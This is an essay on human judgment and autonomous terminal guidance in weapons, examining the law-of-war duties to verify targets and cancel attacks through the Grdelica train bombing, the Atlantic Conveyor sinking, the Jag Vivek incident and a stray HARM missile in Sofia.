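# Human judgment and autonomous terminal guidance: who controls a strike after the target has been chosen

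## How an attack is divided between people and guidance systems

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon during the last part of its flight, called the terminal phase. In many guided missiles, bombs and attack drones, a person chooses the target, and from some point onward a seeker (the sensor and software that find and follow the target) steers the weapon without human help. The seeker may steer for two seconds or several minutes. Armed forces want terminal guidance because a weapon that steers itself keeps flying when the enemy jams the radio link, and because the crew can take cover as soon as it has fired.

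A drone operator might see on screen that soldiers are unloading mortar rounds from a parked pickup truck, and so have good grounds to attack it. The operator marks the truck, the software locks on and takes over the steering, and the picture breaks up as the drone descends. Ten seconds later someone walks up to the truck, who could be a soldier fetching another crate or the neighbour who owns it. The operator cannot see this and could not stop the drone anyway, and the software keeps tracking the outline of a vehicle. The decision to strike was sound when the operator made it, but it is unclear how far it still applies to what the drone hits.

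### From the choice of target to impact

People do most of their work early in an attack. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO doctrine handles targets that planners know about in advance. Staff locate candidate objects, build a folder of intelligence on each, test how reliable the intelligence is, and check with legal advisers whether the object is a lawful target. The commander ranks the objects that pass and approves some of them for attack. Before firing, the attacking unit must confirm, by eye or by sensor, that the object in view is the approved target, a step called positive identification. When a target turns up unexpectedly, people make the same choices in far less time, and in close combat the whole decision may fall to whoever is about to fire.

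After release, the weapon flies mid-course towards the target area using satellite positioning, its own motion sensors or an operator's commands. At some point the seeker switches on. It can detect and lock on to objects only within a limited area, called the acquisition basket, whose size depends on the sensor's range and field of view. After the seeker locks on to one object, the terminal phase begins, ending in impact.

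The order of these steps varies. With lock-on before launch, a person can check what the seeker has fixed on and withhold fire if it is the wrong thing. With lock-on after launch, the seeker looks for the intended target while the weapon is in flight, and perhaps nobody ever sees which object it found.

The last abort point is the last moment at which a person can still stop or divert the weapon. For a rifle bullet, this is the pull of the trigger. The drone described above reaches it when control passes to software, well after take-off and some distance short of the truck.

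The law does not settle when an attack begins or ends, which makes it harder to tie duties to these steps. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) list three points at which an attack might start if the weapon finds its own targets: when someone programs it, when someone activates it, or when it reaches the target area and begins to search. Under one test they consider, an attack begins when a person or object comes into direct danger; under another, it begins with the act that sets it off, such as laying a mine. If an operator pulls a drone away from a target and sends it back five minutes later, that may be the old attack resumed or a new one, and a new one presumably needs a fresh legal assessment.

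### What a person can still change after release

How much control survives release depends on the type of guidance. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | What determines the point of impact | What a person can still change | Last abort point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | The gunner's aim, then gravity and wind | Nothing | Firing |
| Weapon flown to coordinates | A stored position | Usually nothing; with a data link, the position | Release, or the last update the weapon can act on |
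| Laser designation | A laser spot that a person or an aircraft holds on the target | Where the spot rests | Shortly before impact, while the weapon can still turn |
| Steering by video link | An operator's commands | Course and aim point | Shortly before impact, or loss of the link if that comes first |
| Fire-and-forget homing | The seeker's lock on an object | Nothing | Launch |

The top row shows that people were losing control of weapons after release long before software existed. A howitzer shell on a long shot can spend about a minute in the air, and its crew cannot change its course during that time. People aim both the shell and the coordinate-guided bomb at a place. If the truck drives off, the bomb still lands where the truck stood, on an empty road or on whoever has arrived there since. A homing weapon pursues an object, so it follows the truck when the truck moves. This makes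 it far more likely to hit the truck, but the driver's route then determines where the explosion takes place, which may be on a street the operator did not check before launch.

Laser designation lets a person control the weapon for longer. The seeker homes on laser light reflected off the target, so a crew that sees a child run into the picture can move the spot onto open ground and the weapon will follow it. How far the weapon can divert depends on the time left before impact. For example, a weapon that can accelerate sideways at 30 m/s², roughly three times the acceleration of gravity, can shift its point of impact by half the acceleration times the square of the remaining time, which is 60 m with two seconds left and 15 m with one. Every guided weapon reaches a moment after which a command to turn away comes too late to help. Smoke or cloud can also block the beam.

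With a video link, the operator steers the weapon using live video from its camera, often to the last second. The link is most likely to fail near the target, because hills and buildings block radio signals as a drone descends and jamming tends to be strongest close to the forces it protects. If the video cuts out there, the weapon is lost unless an onboard guidance system can finish the flight.

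Fire-and-forget weapons need nothing from the operator after launch. A gunner locks the seeker onto an image, such as the heat image of a tank, and fires. The missile then keeps comparing new images with the stored one. Boulanin and colleagues describe these weapons as missiles and other smart munitions that nobody can recall once launched. Sari treats them as carrying out an engagement decision that a human has already made, though governments and the Red Cross differ on which weapons legally count as autonomous.

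Real weapons mix these arrangements. In the opening scene, the operator flies the drone by video link until marking the truck, and from then on it is a fire-and-forget weapon. Some modern cruise missiles fly to coordinates that a controller can change during flight. Knowing a particular weapon's last abort point, and how many seconds then remain before impact, is therefore more useful than knowing which row of the table it belongs in.

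### Twenty seconds without an operator

In an illustrative case not based on any particular weapon, an operator hands control to the software when the drone is 500 m from the truck. At 25 m/s, the drone covers that distance in 20 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 28 m, and a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) moves 280 m.

Turned round, these distances show what the operator would have to check before handing over. To be sure that nobody on foot will be standing at the truck on impact, the operator needs a circle of 28 m around it to be empty, about 2,500 square metres or a third of a football pitch. The warhead enlarges the circle. If its fragments are dangerous out to 10 m, the radius becomes 38 m. In general

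R = r + v × D / V

where R is the radius to clear, r the danger radius of the warhead, v the speed of whoever might approach, D the distance the weapon flies alone and V its speed. For cars, even with r at zero, the circle covers some 25 hectares. An operator looking at a truck in an open field can make the check for pedestrians. In a village street, walls and doorways hide people who are well inside 28 m, and hardly anyone could clear 25 hectares of traffic by looking at a drone's camera picture.

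The length of time a weapon flies without supervision matters more than the distance it covers. At 250 m/s, a missile crosses 500 m in two seconds, and a pedestrian can move less than 3 m in that time. If a glide bomb spends its last minute without supervision, a pedestrian can move 84 m and a car 840 m.

Even with a working video link, a pedestrian can walk some distance after the last point at which the operator can abort, because the operator takes time to react. If the operator needs three seconds to notice someone, decide, and turn the drone away, that point is 75 m from the truck, and a pedestrian can cover about 4 m after the drone passes it. Handing over to the guidance system at 500 m raises that distance to 28 m.

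### The duties in Additional Protocol I

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but the pickup meets it only by its use, and so only for as long as that use lasts.

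Article 57 then gives attackers a series of duties:

- Throughout military operations they must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects (paragraph 1).
- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military ones, that they have no special protection and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking them (paragraph 2(a)(i), the duty of target verification).
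- The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental harm to civilians or at least keep it to a minimum (paragraph 2(a)(ii)).
- They must not decide to launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (paragraph 2(a)(iii), the rule of proportionality).
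- Attackers must cancel an attack, or suspend it, once "it becomes apparent" that the target is no military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm to expect would be excessive in the same sense (paragraph 2(b)).

Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that it is the object the weapon will hit. He calls the last step individuation, and it is the most vulnerable to what happens after the weapon is released. The duty to verify applies to the particular object, so it is not enough to know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without checking whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. On Sari's reading, the duty continues until the engagement begins. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require forces to keep reassessing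 a target even after it is on an approved list.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. By Sari's account, Norway asks that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the consequences of a misidentification. This seems right for guided weapons, though it gives little guidance to an operator who has ten seconds to decide.

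"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, states rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" correct identification. The duty is therefore to make the effort, and a strike that kills civilians does not by itself prove a breach. Several states also tied the duty to the time of the decision. Austria joined on the understanding that a commander's decision is judged by the information actually available at the time, and Algeria interprets "feasible" according to the information and means available at the time.

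Such declarations protect an operator from being judged in hindsight, but they do less to excuse a failure of foresight. Proportionality depends on the harm that "may be expected", and someone who hands a drone over to its software for 20 seconds on a busy street can expect the scene to change in that time. The duty to choose weapons with care supports the same conclusion, because when a commander has both a weapon that the crew can call off and one that it cannot, choosing between them is itself a precaution. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues found a common assumption among states that the legal assessment has to come closer to the use of force when the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present, but states had not worked out in any detail how close it has to be.

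Unlike the other duties, the duty to cancel is worded without reference to planners or commanders. Sari traces the separate treatment of those who launch an attack to a 1973 Red Cross commentary, which reasoned that earlier observations may turn out partly wrong and that circumstances may have changed since the planning. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to the terminal phase. But a reason to cancel must become apparent, which requires someone to be watching, and there must be a way to stop the weapon. Lawyers also dispute whether the duty continues at all after the weapon is released.

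Not every military power has accepted these rules as treaty law. The Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey do not appear in the entry. China, the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine are parties, so the Protocol binds both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war, where drones with this kind of guidance have spread fastest.

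Customary law binds all states, including those that have not ratified the treaty, and covers much of the same ground. It arises from consistent practice that states accept as law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent years collecting that practice. Henckaerts, summarising the ICRC's study in 2005, listed the definition of a military objective, verification, care in the choice of weapons, proportionality and the duty to cancel as customary rules in both wars between states and civil wars. Customary rules that cover civil wars also bind armed opposition groups. Custom does not make the rules more precise, and Henckaerts concedes that the study adds nothing to the treaty on how to weigh military advantage against civilian losses.

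Rule 19 of the study is weaker than Article 57(2)(b) in one respect, because it requires a party only to do "everything feasible to cancel or suspend" an attack that has become unlawful. Article 57(2)(b) has no such qualification. A crew that has fired a missile it cannot recall has nothing feasible left to do, so it is hard to see how it has breached Rule 19. Any fault would have to lie in the earlier decision to fire that missile at that place.

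### Three kinds of change

Three things can go wrong at the scene in the seconds after the last abort point, and each affects a different part of the legal assessment.

The target's status can change. Once the soldiers have finished unloading the neighbour's pickup and left in another vehicle, it no longer contributes to military action and is a civilian object again. Sari cites a larger example from the British manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Objects that are military by nature are less likely to lose that status, but the status of the people in them can still change. A tank's crew can climb out with their hands up or lie wounded beside it, and attackers may not target people who have surrendered or whom wounds have left defenceless. A seeker that tracks shape or heat does not detect these changes, because the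 truck has the same outline before and after.

Civilians can enter the area, like the person walking up to the pickup. The truck is still a lawful target and the operator's verification still holds, but the proportionality of the attack has changed. One passer-by does not automatically make the strike unlawful. Destroying a truckload of mortar rounds on its way to a firing position may justify the risk to that person when destroying a nearly empty truck would not, and a school bus pulling up alongside would change the balance again. Somebody has to make that judgement, and nobody can after the handover. The operator can make it in advance by asking who could reach the truck in 20 seconds and whether the strike would still be acceptable if they did.

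The seeker can also shift to another object. If a van passes in front of the targeted pickup, or smoke drifts across it, the seeker may lock onto a similar truck parked nearby when the view clears. What the operator established about the first truck doesn't apply to the second, so the drone is about to hit an object that no person has verified. For attacks on people, the Norwegian manual requires forces to identify the individual again if they lose sight of them. A seeker that loses its lock and then locks on again does something comparable by matching images, but nobody checks the match. Looking carefully at the street before handover offers little protection against this error. The risk depends on how well the software tells one vehicle from another, which engineers can measure before anyone fires the weapon.

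## The Grdelica train, 1999: an operator steering by video

In the spring of 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, a passenger train came onto a bridge while an American guided weapon was flying towards the bridge. The weapon carried a camera, and a crew member in the launching aircraft could steer it by the picture almost until impact. Unlike the drone operator in the earlier example, the crew had a working video link and control in the last seconds, but the weapon still hit the train. The crew then released a second weapon at the same bridge.

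The fullest official account comes from a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and reported in June 2000. The committee put the strike at about 11.40 a.m. on 12 April. The target was a railway bridge over the Južna Morava river in the Grdelica gorge, in southern Serbia. NATO described the bridge as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The train was running from Belgrade towards the Macedonian border. The first bomb cut one of its coaches in half, and the second hit parts of the train that had slid forward along the bridge.

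The committee put the casualties at no fewer than ten dead and 15 injured. Human Rights Watch's *Incidents Involving Civilian Deaths in Operation Allied Force*, which draws on a visit to the site that August, lists 20 dead: 12 named victims, five whose remains were unidentified, and three missing. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* (2019) gives 15 identified dead and an assumed total of more than 50, though the ministry concedes that nobody ever established the exact number. One reason the counts differ is that there was no passenger list and the carriages were still burning six hours later, as the Belgrade magazine Vreme reported from the scene in *Speed Train 393 Tragedy* (1999). Twenty seems the best-supported figure. None of these counts separates those killed by the first bomb from those killed by the second.

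### What the crew could see and control

The committee called the bombs laser-guided, probably by mistake. It also quoted the US Deputy Defense Secretary, John Hamre, who spoke of an "electro-optically guided" bomb, meaning one that steers by a camera image. Human Rights Watch identifies the weapon as an AGM-130, a rocket-boosted bomb, and the aircraft as an F-15E, which carries a pilot and a weapons systems officer.

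According to *AGM-130 Missile*, a US Air Force fact sheet from Air Combat Command, a television or infrared camera in the weapon's seeker sends its picture to a cockpit monitor throughout the flight, and an officer in the crew can correct the weapon's path by data link in mid-course. Once the target comes into view, the officer either locks the seeker onto an aim point or steers by hand until impact. The Federation of American Scientists puts this step at 15 seconds before impact, and gives the weapon a range of 15 to 40 nautical miles (28 to 74 km) and a 2,000-pound warhead. After lock-on the weapon homes on the aim point by itself, but the officer can still shift that point by hand as long as the data link holds.

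At a press conference the next day, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described what the crew saw. The pilot, as Clark called the person in control, had launched from many miles away and could not see the bridge directly. He was watching a screen about five inches across, concentrating on one point on the bridge, when "with less than a second to go he caught a flash of movement". By then, Clark said, the bomb was locked and he could not "dump" it. Since the officer can override a lock, the lock alone can't have stopped him, so Clark's explanation depends on how little time was left.

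The crew would have had little warning from the picture before that. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a train covers about 420 m in 15 seconds, so when an officer would normally lock on, this one was probably still outside the frame of a camera pointed at the bridge. The crew could have checked the bridge carefully and correctly found it empty.

### Less than a second, or seven

At the press conference, Clark played video from the bomb's camera, in which the train seemed to appear suddenly. In January 2000 the German daily *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that the recording ran much too fast. Its reporter, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), timed 2.3 seconds on the tape between the train clearly entering the picture and the impact, which implied a train speed of 300 km/h. At 100 km/h, which the reporter thought was probably still far too high, the train would have taken 6.9 seconds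 to cover the same stretch of track. The website is partisan and hostile to NATO, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and US officials confirmed that the video ran at three times its real speed.

They also explained why the video ran too fast. According to Agence France-Presse's *Tape of NATO strike on train shown at three times normal* (2000), intelligence analysts in Italy routinely watched such footage at double speed. Someone passed the file to NATO's military headquarters in Belgium without resetting the speed, the transfer lost the timing data, and software for sending the video over the internet then removed frames that looked alike. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, separately told Amnesty International that the press office was at fault for not slowing the tape down. The two accounts differ in detail, but both describe haste and carelessness, and neither suggests a deliberate fake.

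NATO's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reported that NATO had known of the error since October 1999, that the US Air Force saw "no reason" to make it public, and that the sped-up video stayed on NATO's website.

The correction triples the time between the train's appearance and the impact. It does not directly contradict Clark, who was speaking of when the operator noticed the train, which may have been some time after it appeared. But even on the accelerated tape, the train was visible for 2.3 seconds, more than twice Clark's "less than a second". If both Clark's statement and the corrected timing are right, the train was on the screen for about six seconds before the operator noticed it.

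Pentagon spokesman P.J. Crowley told CBS that the error changed nothing, because the crew could not have diverted the missile "before the train came into their field of vision". That would be true of any crew, and it leaves open whether they could have diverted it after the train appeared. NATO military spokesman Michael Phillips said that the pilot could not, and told Agence France-Presse that the small monochrome monitor had hidden the train's approach until the last instant.

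Whether seven seconds would have been enough depends on how sharply the bomb could turn, which the Air Force has not published. Suppose the operator needed three seconds to react, like the drone operator in the earlier example, and the bomb could accelerate sideways at a modest 10 m/s². In the remaining four seconds, it could shift its point of impact by 80 m. The committee cited an estimate that the bridge was 50 m long, so the bomb would have landed clear of it, though a warhead of that size might still have killed passengers from there. On these assumptions, an alert operator might have diverted the bomb in the seven seconds shown by the corrected tape, but could not have reacted in time with only one second left.

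### The committee's finding on the first bomb

The ICTY committee learned of the dispute through Ekkehard Wenz, a German who had sent the prosecutor a technical study of the footage. Wenz argued that the weapons systems officer had considerably more time to react than NATO alleged, and that he had aimed at the train on purpose. The committee examined the frames in the study and rejected the second claim. The cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train comes into view only while the bomb is in flight. A few seconds before impact, the aim point drops by a couple of feet, which the committee took as a sign that the officer had been aiming at a spot on the span before the train appeared.

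The committee found that even on Wenz's estimate the operator had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react. It concluded that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, that nobody had deliberately targeted the train, and that the person controlling the bomb had failed to recognise the train's arrival. It therefore saw no sufficient basis for an investigation. Human Rights Watch (2000) similarly wrote in a photo caption that the pilot "failed to observe the approaching train".

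The committee's finding that nobody aimed at the train is convincing, but its treatment of the crew's workload is less so. The committee thought it irrelevant whether the pilot or the weapons systems officer had controlled the bomb, because either would have been busy with several tasks, including keeping the aircraft in the air. But in a two-seat aircraft, the pilot flies so that the officer can attend to the weapon. The committee's evidence was also thin. It worked only from documents, relied heavily on NATO's press statements, and received what it called a general reply to the list of questions it sent NATO.

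The first bomb shows that having a person in control during the terminal phase does not by itself protect civilians. The operator's task was accuracy. Clark invited reporters to stare at the aim point, as the pilot had done, so that they would see how suddenly the train appeared. In that description, the pilot was doing the work of a seeker. Watching the railway line was a separate task, and in Clark's account no one was assigned to it. The small screen made that task harder, and seven seconds left little time to switch from one to the other.

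Some of the protection would have had to come before the weapon was released. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) argues that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area to look for trains and delayed the attack until the line was clear. Flying over would have exposed a crew to air defences that the AGM-130's long range is meant to avoid. A train at 100 km/h also covers 1.7 km every minute, so the check would soon have been out of date. Still, a train can reach a bridge only along the track, which makes it much easier to look out for than a pedestrian in a village. The train at Grdelica was also a regular service on an international line. Residents told Vreme that they had expected an attack on the bridge, though not in the middle of the day. The committee's findings on the strike do not discuss whether NATO could have checked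 for trains or chosen another hour.

### The second release

Clark said the pilot used a second bomb because he realised he had hit the train instead of the bridge and thought his mission was still unfinished. He turned the aircraft round for another attack and aimed at the far end of the bridge, away from the side on which the train had arrived. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and he recognised at the last moment that the train had moved across the bridge. Clark called this "an uncanny accident".

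How long the crew had to think between the strikes is uncertain. Jungle World's *Keine Fragen mehr* (2000), an article in a German weekly, says the bombs hit a few minutes apart. The Australian Civil-Military Centre's *Grdelica train bombing* (2024), a set of slides for a law-of-war exercise, says the second strike followed "momentarily". Clark's version requires at least enough time to turn the aircraft, pick a new aim point and guide in another weapon, so the operator was no longer reacting to a surprise.

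Neither Clark nor the committee reported a guidance failure, in which a bomb leaves its aim point, locks onto something else or loses its link. Smoke obscured the picture and may have prevented the operator from steering away at the last moment. But the crew did not need the picture to know that a passenger train was at the bridge, because they had already hit it. If smoke hid where the carriages had come to rest, the crew had reason to hold back the second bomb until someone could see.

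The best defence of the crew is that they expected the far end to be clear. Clark implied this by presenting the train's slide across the bridge as unforeseeable. The bridge, which he called "relatively long", was 50 m, about the length of two passenger carriages, so no aim point on it could have been far from the train. A second 2,000-pound warhead also threatened anyone climbing out of the wreck or coming to help. A resident told Vreme that people had run to the bridge after the explosion and found the carriages in flames.

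The second release was therefore a failure of judgment, and would have been one even with a perfect seeker. It might still have been lawful if cutting the line at that moment had justified the further deaths expected, but Amnesty notes that NATO never made that argument. Amnesty says the decision appears to have violated Article 57, because the crew knew about the train and should have stopped. It adds that Clark's explanation suggests the pilot understood his orders to be to destroy the bridge however many civilians died. That is a lot to infer from a few sentences at a press conference, but the point about Article 57 does not depend on it. Whether the second bomb continued the first attack, which the crew then had a duty to suspend, or began a new one, someone had to weigh the bridge against the people on the train, and nothing in Clark's account indicates that anyone did.

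The ICTY committee, which had Amnesty's report among its papers, made a rival assessment of the same strike. Its members held "divided views" on whether the conduct of the pilot or the weapons systems officer had an element of recklessness when the second bomb was dropped, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They also saw no reason to look into the responsibility of anyone higher in the chain of command. The committee did not set out the arguments for either view on recklessness.

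The split is hard to reconcile with the outcome. The committee's test was whether credible information tended to show that individuals may have committed crimes within the tribunal's jurisdiction, and some members evidently thought that the crew might have been reckless. The prosecutor's discretion may explain this. The committee noted that she could apply a higher standard, and that she also considered the prospects of proving a crime against a particular person. In any case, a decision not to investigate individuals for crimes does not establish that the attack complied with Article 57, so Amnesty's conclusion is compatible with the committee's.

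There is little evidence that NATO reviewed the second release. When Amnesty's delegates raised it in Brussels in February 2000, the officials they met said they had not known of a second bomb. One of them, Assistant Secretary General Edgar Buckley, reasoned that if Clark had described one, an internal investigation must have cleared the pilot.

Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing 70 to 75 civilians by the committee's estimate. According to Amnesty's summary of NATO's account, staff at the air operations centre in Italy pointed out during the attack that Serb forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. The attacks stopped while another crew checked the vehicles through binoculars, and the committee counted this in the airmen's favour. In his account of Grdelica, Clark does not mention anyone outside the aircraft questioning the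 second release, or the crew asking whether to go ahead.

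## Missiles that lost their target and struck something else

The first bomb at Grdelica hit the bridge the crew had aimed at, but a homing missile can lose its selected target, or never find it, and hit something that nobody in the launching aircraft had selected. This happened to a container ship in the Falklands War, to a freighter near Hawaii and, in a different form, to a house in Sofia. In all three cases, the strike could not be aborted after launch.

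### How a seeker finds a target and loses it

An aircraft crew attacking a ship from long range measures the ship's position with radar and loads it into the missile. The missile flies low over the water with its own radar off so that the ship's crew will not detect the signal. It turns the radar on only near the expected position, to sweep the sea ahead. Every large metal object in the area it searches, called the acquisition basket, returns an echo. The software picks the echo that best matches its settings, which may favour the strongest echo or the one nearest the expected position. It then tracks that echo and ignores everything outside a narrow window around it.

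A radar echo contains much less information than a picture. Its strength depends on the ship's size, shape and angle to the radar beam, so a cargo ship lying side-on can return a stronger echo than a larger warship pointing straight at the missile.

The seeker has to search a large area because ships move. The US Navy's Harpoon missile has a nominal range of 65 miles and flies at 684 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), so a shot at full range takes 5.7 minutes. In that time a warship at 20 knots covers 3.5 km, in a direction that the firing crew may not be able to predict. To be sure of finding it, the seeker has to search a circle of that radius, or 39 square kilometres of sea, and it could lock on to any other ship there.

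Defenders try to make the seeker lose the ship by firing chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that return a strong echo and drift with the wind while the ship moves away, or by using jammers to mask the ship's echo with noise. A seeker that loses the echo can search again, which is called reacquisition. By then the missile is closer, the crew's measurement of the target is older, and the intended ship may have turned or left the search area.

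Anti-radar missiles detect an enemy radar's signal and steer towards its source, so their target profile is a type of radar signal rather than an echo. If the radar's crew switches it off, the missile has nothing to steer by unless it has stored where the signal came from.

### Atlantic Conveyor, 25 May 1982

During the Falklands War, two Argentine Navy pilots fired two French-built Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British fleet. Both hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and stores.

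In 1983, the member of parliament Tam Dalyell asked how the fleet had deflected the missiles. The defence minister Peter Blaker replied that the Argentines had fired at the carrier battle group, and that the fleet had taken standard protective measures, including chaff (Hansard, 1983). He said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which was "at the edge of their search area".

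*Atlantic Conveyor*, a self-published website that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, gives a more detailed reconstruction. The pilots flew in low and climbed twice to use their radar. On the second climb they saw one small contact with two large ones behind it. They picked the largest, passed its position to the missiles, fired and turned for home. Brooks plotted the bearings and distances and concluded that the small contact was probably the frigate Ambuscade and the large ones Atlantic Conveyor and the aircraft carrier Hermes. The pilots had most likely picked Hermes, the longer, wider and taller of the two. The Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, an archive entry for a situation report from Hermes, also gives the carrier as the target.

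The pilots knew their target only as the biggest of three echoes. Radar could have misled them as easily as it misled a missile's seeker. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the fleet, had stationed two merchant ships elsewhere as decoy carriers, and the pilots happened to fly around them.

In the roughly three minutes between detection and impact, Hermes turned her bow towards the missiles to shrink her radar echo, and both she and Ambuscade fired chaff. Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff. Her captain, Ian North, could not point the bow at the missiles because cluster bombs filled a magazine there, so he needed to turn the stern towards them. But Hermes ordered him onto a heading of 040°, at right angles to the missiles' heading of about 130°.

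The width of hull that a ship shows to an approaching missile is roughly

W = L sin θ + B cos θ

where L is the ship's length, B its beam and θ the angle between its heading and the missile's path. Atlantic Conveyor was 212 m long and 28 m wide. On her original course of 170° she showed about 158 m. With her stern to the missiles she would have shown 28 m, and on the course that Hermes ordered she showed the full 212 m. Echo strength does not follow width exactly, but the order clearly made her more conspicuous.

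Brooks suspects that the order was a mistake. A turn of 40° to port would have put the ship on 130°, with her stern to the missiles, and in the rush someone may have sent this as a turn to port onto 040°. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Woodward told Brooks that he would have countermanded the order if he had known about it, and the captain of Hermes could not explain it.

On this reconstruction, the seekers switched on about five miles from where Hermes had been, less than half a minute before impact. The missiles may have followed chaff at first. After passing astern of Ambuscade, they searched again, with Hermes bow-on ahead of them and Atlantic Conveyor almost side-on. Witnesses on the bridge of Hermes saw the missiles head for her bows and then veer away. Their account fits Blaker's statement, since a missile can fly towards a ship before its seeker has locked onto anything.

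The website's account of what the seekers did is inferred from ships' tracks and eyewitness reports, so the role of the chaff remains uncertain. There is still a strong case that the missiles struck Atlantic Conveyor in place of Hermes, because the largest echo was probably Hermes at launch and probably Atlantic Conveyor a few minutes later, after the ships had turned.

Twelve of those aboard died, including North. The British also lost ten helicopters, so their troops had to cross the islands on foot. The ship was legally a military objective because it was carrying helicopters and munitions for the fleet, but the seekers did nothing to ensure that the missiles hit a lawful target. A hospital ship of the same size, at the same angle, could have returned much the same echo.

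The Ministry of Defence convened a Board of Inquiry on 21 June to find out, according to *Atlantic Conveyor*, what more anyone could have done to save the ship after the hit. The missile's search was a problem for the Argentine Navy, which had lost its chance to hit a carrier.

### Jag Vivek, 12 December 1988

The Indian freighter Jag Vivek was bound for Singapore when she crossed the Pacific Missile Range, off the Hawaiian island of Kauai, during a US Navy exercise. A fighter from the aircraft carrier Constellation had fired a Harpoon missile with no explosive charge at an old ship used as a target. The missile instead tore into the freighter's superstructure near the radio room and killed a 36-year-old crewman. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) put the missile's weight at 1,000 pounds, which is heavy enough to kill without a warhead at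 nearly the speed of sound.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported the Navy's statement that the missile's guidance system had locked onto the freighter instead of the hulk. The Navy explained that the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target". A Navy spokesman, Petty Officer Paul Floyd, said that the freighter had "diverted" the missile, although the ship had done nothing except return an echo.

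Floyd also said the pilot had launched from beyond visual range of both ships. The pilot therefore depended on others to keep the area clear. The Navy had issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings on marine radio at certain times of day. Its standard practice was to survey the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and Floyd found it "difficult to believe" that nobody had done so.

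The freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, gave a different account, saying that the range had told him what course to steer and, 40 minutes before the hit, that he was out of the danger area. At an assumed 15 knots, his ship would have covered another 18 km between that message and the hit. Both accounts could be partly right. The staff might have drawn the danger area around the hulk without allowing for a missile that locked onto something else, or the freighter might have left one closed area and entered another.

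The timing suggests an error before launch. Even at full range, the missile would have flown for less than six minutes, and a freighter at 15 knots moves less than 3 km in that time. The freighter Jag Vivek must already have been near the missile's path when the pilot fired. Unlike the train at Grdelica, it could have been found before launch.

The State Department apologised to the Indian embassy, and the Navy promised to investigate the incident, including the captain's claim. It is unclear whether the Navy changed its procedures as a result.

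### Sofia, 28 April 1999

Sixteen days after the attack at Grdelica, a NATO pilot over Yugoslavia fired a HARM, an American anti-radar missile. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, as saying that the pilot fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav ground radar locked onto the aircraft. The radar then went off the air, and the missile "strayed from its target". It wrecked an empty house in a suburb of the Bulgarian capital, three miles from the centre, but nobody was hurt. Bulgaria's defence minister confirmed the next day that the missile was NATO's, according to OHR (1999), a news summary from the international administrator's office in Bosnia.

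*NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites analysts who said that a HARM without a signal to follow would fly to the end of its range and fall. The newspaper put that range at 30 miles in its text and 50 in its graphic. The house stood 30 to 40 miles beyond the border, depending on the report, so the longer figure fits better. The same analysts speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot near Bulgaria and then switched off their radar. That is possible, but radar crews ordinarily switch off to protect themselves from anti-radar missiles, so such a plan isn't needed to explain what happened.

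The seeker lost its target, and the missile's direction and remaining range determined where it landed. Nothing in NATO's account suggests that the seeker found another target. The pilot was under threat and had little time to consider what lay beyond the radar. Planners, who had more time and knew that radars can switch off, could have worked out in advance the positions from which a HARM might overshoot into Bulgaria.

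In a written answer in June, Baroness Symons told the House of Lords that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory during the campaign (Hansard, 1999). NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft, she said, and the sixth was probably Yugoslav. None had injured anyone.

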